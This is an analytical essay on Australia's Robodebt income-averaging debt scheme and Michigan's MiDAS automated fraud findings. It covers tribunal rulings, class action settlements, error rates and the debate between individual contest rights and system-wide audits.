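Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax data only started an investigation. Compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and could demand information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it, according to an extract from the inquiry's report published on Self-Employed Australia's website. If they did not, the department automatically raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

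The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so the cook might have needed payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. If she never saw the letter, not replying still counted against her. The government could then take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Australian government used Robodebt to assert at least A$1.763 billion in debts that had no legal basis against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or about seven in eight.

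Some of these people had been paid incorrectly. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, another Federal Court judge, Murphy (2021), declared a debt invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's earnings were constant. A debt could be invalid on this basis even if the amount was right. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the amount the government claimed unlawfully, and people may have owed some of it.

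### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

On paper, welfare recipients had a better right to challenge decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR provides. The independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal reviewed welfare decisions free of charge. Its members could consider new evidence and replace the department's decision with their own.

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis of Robodebt's income averaging in a series of decisions from 2016, and on 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings against the method, according to Bill Shorten, the minister who later dealt with the scheme's aftermath. The Goulburn Post reports that Carney held recipients were not responsible for supplying payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was not strong enough evidence that they owed one.

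Each ruling settled one person's case. The department did not accept Carney's reasoning and stop the scheme, nor did it appeal, which would have let a court decide the question for everyone. The tribunal did not normally publish welfare rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily find Carney's reasons and use them.

The manager of the government's appeals branch later admitted that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than one decision a week per person, and a few people could have searched for the rulings on averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes that the inquiry found no system for doing so in either of the responsible departments.

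A check on the whole scheme also failed. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that another official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The Commission cleared four others. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

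Lawsuits by individuals brought the question to court. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the government recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule. Deanna Amato also sued, with lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid. In September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the government conceded her case and announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

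### Refunds and two settlements

The government promised in 2020 to cancel the averaged debts and refund the money it had collected. By the time of the first class action settlement, it had returned A$707.9 million, about 94 per cent of that money, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), an official summary of Murphy's judgment. Recipients did not have to prove that their debts were wrong.

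The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people. After A$8.4 million in court-approved legal costs, that left about A$263 each. It mainly compensated them for the time the government had held their money. Murphy considered this a favourable result because he thought the claims for distress were weak. He called the scheme "a shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

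Much of that evidence appeared later. A new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In her July 2023 report, Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", as SBS reported. She found that by early 2017 it was apparent that Robodebt was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then. She thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead.

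The inquiry still made compensation more likely, because it published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two group members used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly disregarded the possibility. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

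Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. People the government took money from can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who actually owed at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to can now claim too. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

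About 125,000 people will share the money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). But this time people had to register, and only 34.4 per cent of the group did. Beach thought the rate neither impressive nor troubling, and noted that many group members probably struggle with any bureaucracy. One objector had made the same point, adding that nobody had to register for the first settlement. Any money left over goes back to the government. The government could have automatically paid the A$1,750 to people whose bank details it still had, since that payment requires no evidence of harm.

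SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount, so most of the cost appears to be money the government had no right to claim.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The software checked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could average a person's income, in its case over a quarter of a year. Suppose a carpenter earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and received $300 a week in benefits for the remaining eight. MiDAS would assign $500 of earnings to each of the 13 weeks, so he would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

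The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant had stopped using when benefits ended. As a federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), claimants had ten days to answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether they had intentionally provided false information, and the form did not explain why the agency suspected them. If claimants did not answer, MiDAS treated their silence as evidence of intent, which fraud requires, and determined that they had committed fraud.

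The penalty was up to four times the benefits. The carpenter would have had to repay $2,400 and pay a penalty of $9,600, with interest. He had 30 days to appeal, but if he hadn't seen the questionnaire, he might not see the decision either. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages.

After claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement and began to recheck old ones. It first reviewed 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 covered about 62,800 cases:

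| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that is about 44,000 wrong accusations, or 70 per cent of the total. Unlike an overturn rate, this comes close to a true error rate, because the agency did not wait for people to appeal. "Wrong" means that the evidence did not show fraud, though some of these claimants may have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The lower rate where staff took part suggests that they caught some errors, but they may have handled different kinds of cases. Almost half of the findings involving staff were still wrong, which fits the earlier evidence that reviewers rarely override software.

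The agency refunded about $21 million. People who also wanted compensation had to sue, and the case of Grant Bauserman and other claimants reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The state argued that they had missed the deadline to sue, which it counted from the fraud notices. In 2019 the court held that the deadline should be counted from when the state took their money. In 2022 it ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

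### What reversal could not restore

The two governments were much better at reversing their decisions than at making restitution for the harm:

| | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Cancelled A$1.763 billion in debts | Overturned about 44,000 fraud findings |
| Refunds | About A$751 million | About $21 million |
| Further payments | A$112 million in the first settlement, A$475 million in the second | $20 million |
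| From the start of the scheme to agreement on the last payment | 10 years | 9 years |

Suppose the cook borrowed the A$5,850 on a credit card at 20 per cent interest in 2017 and got her refund in 2020. Three years of simple interest cost her A$3,510. The fixed payment of A$1,750 covers about half of that and arrives about ten years after she borrowed. She can recover the rest only by asking for an individual assessment, documenting the loss and waiting until at least 2028.

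Some losses cannot be repaid with money. In Australia, people went without food, and several killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. In Michigan, some of the accused went bankrupt, and a fraud finding could make it harder to get a job. A refund does not restore a lost tenancy or remove a bankruptcy from a credit file. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering Robodebt caused. Requiring someone to check each debt before it was collected would have prevented much of this harm and cost far less.

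The second settlement also has limits that a court could hardly avoid. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the A$475 million for financing the case. People get nothing if they sent in payslips and the government then calculated their debts from their actual income. Both judges considered this fair because those debts were not based on averaging, but the group includes people who spent weeks finding documents that the government should have requested from their employers.

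### Whether individual rights are enough

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, argue for individual rights in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They observe that proposals in the United States have focused on supervising whole systems, for example through audits and impact assessments, and have neglected the person who receives the decision. She may know something about her case that no auditor would find. Letting her respond also respects her as someone with a stake in the result, which is one reason courts give people a hearing even when the outcome seems obvious.

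Kaminski and Urban think a bare right to contest is not enough. They compare existing laws by how precisely they specify the procedure and whether they also include a rule for deciding who should win. Article 22 of the GDPR provides little of either. American law on credit card disputes is much more specific. It requires the card company to investigate by a deadline and bars it from collecting the disputed amount in the meantime. Kaminski and Urban also think individual challenges complement systemic regulation, because many similar complaints can reveal a fault in the system.

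The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made the opposing case in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), arguing that appeals could not keep a large welfare programme accurate. Few claimants appeal, for the same reasons as in Medicare, and each successful appeal corrects only one decision. He wanted agencies to test samples of their decisions and correct the causes of error. Aziz Huq applies a similar idea to software in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that human review reliably improves decisions, and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which depends on testing the system as a whole.

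Robodebt is strong evidence for Mashaw's view. People with Robodebt debts could get a free, independent review by people with full power to change the result, yet the scheme ran for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. A detailed procedure of the kind Kaminski and Urban describe would have helped those who used it. If 5 per cent of the 433,000 had disputed their debts and collection had stopped while they did, about 21,700 people would have kept their money during the dispute, and the other 411,000 would have gained nothing. A rule that the government must prove a debt before claiming it would have protected all 433,000, whether or not they complained.

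Audits would have found the faults quickly. A careful auditor checking a random sample of 100 of Michigan's fully automated fraud findings would almost certainly have found more than 70 to be wrong. The check would have taken a few weeks, and the state could have done it before it seized the first tax refund. In Australia, checking a few hundred averaged debts against employers' payroll records would have shown the same kind of problem.

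But somebody has to act on what an audit finds. Australian officials had legal advice against averaging and did not tell Cabinet, and the Ombudsman's investigation helped shield the scheme for two more years. An audit body that depends on the department for its documents can be misled as the Ombudsman was. A department has less control over outsiders with a grievance. Amato's lawsuit helped to end Robodebt and the claimants' lawsuit prompted Michigan's review, so individual legal action had a large part in stopping both systems. It worked only when people had lawyers and a forum whose ruling the government could not confine to one case.

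The most useful reform may be a rule that when a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision, the agency must appeal within a fixed time or stop using the method on everyone. Murphy made a similar point about Robodebt, saying the government should have heeded the tribunal or taken the question to a court. An agency could fairly object that one tribunal member may be wrong, or that members may contradict each other. The right to appeal addresses this objection, and a court could let the programme continue in the meantime if the agency's case looked strong. If the agency loses, it should reopen the affected cases without waiting for each person to ask, as Michigan eventually did.

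### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would combine people's control over their own cases with control over the system as a whole. It recommended that the welfare agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery, and that important tribunal rulings be brought to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions and a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people would have a clear path to review and the rules and algorithms would be published.

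In November 2023 the government accepted the recommendations on the framework and the audit body, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023). But iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* points out that the recommendations were only to "consider" them. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024 and can refer and escalate important cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has also carried out the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and on cooperating with the Ombudsman.

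The framework itself has been slower to change. In April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that "nothing has changed", while the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support. According to the version of her article in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer of some of these decisions can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, a person can win a review and still get the same result from the same rules.

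Agencies still do not always follow the tribunal. In August 2024 it cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating debts affected by "income apportionment", another way of spreading income over time. Two months later the department said it would keep to its own interpretation of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four agencies learn from tribunal rulings and found that two of them, including the welfare agency, had no agency-wide approach.

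From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require government agencies and most larger businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The term "computer program" is broad enough to include programs that apply fixed rules, so the requirement would cover a scheme like Robodebt. But it does not require agencies or businesses to notify each person affected, and it creates no right to an explanation or a review. The cook could have learned from such a policy that a program used tax data to raise welfare debts, but not necessarily that it had divided her year's wages by 26.
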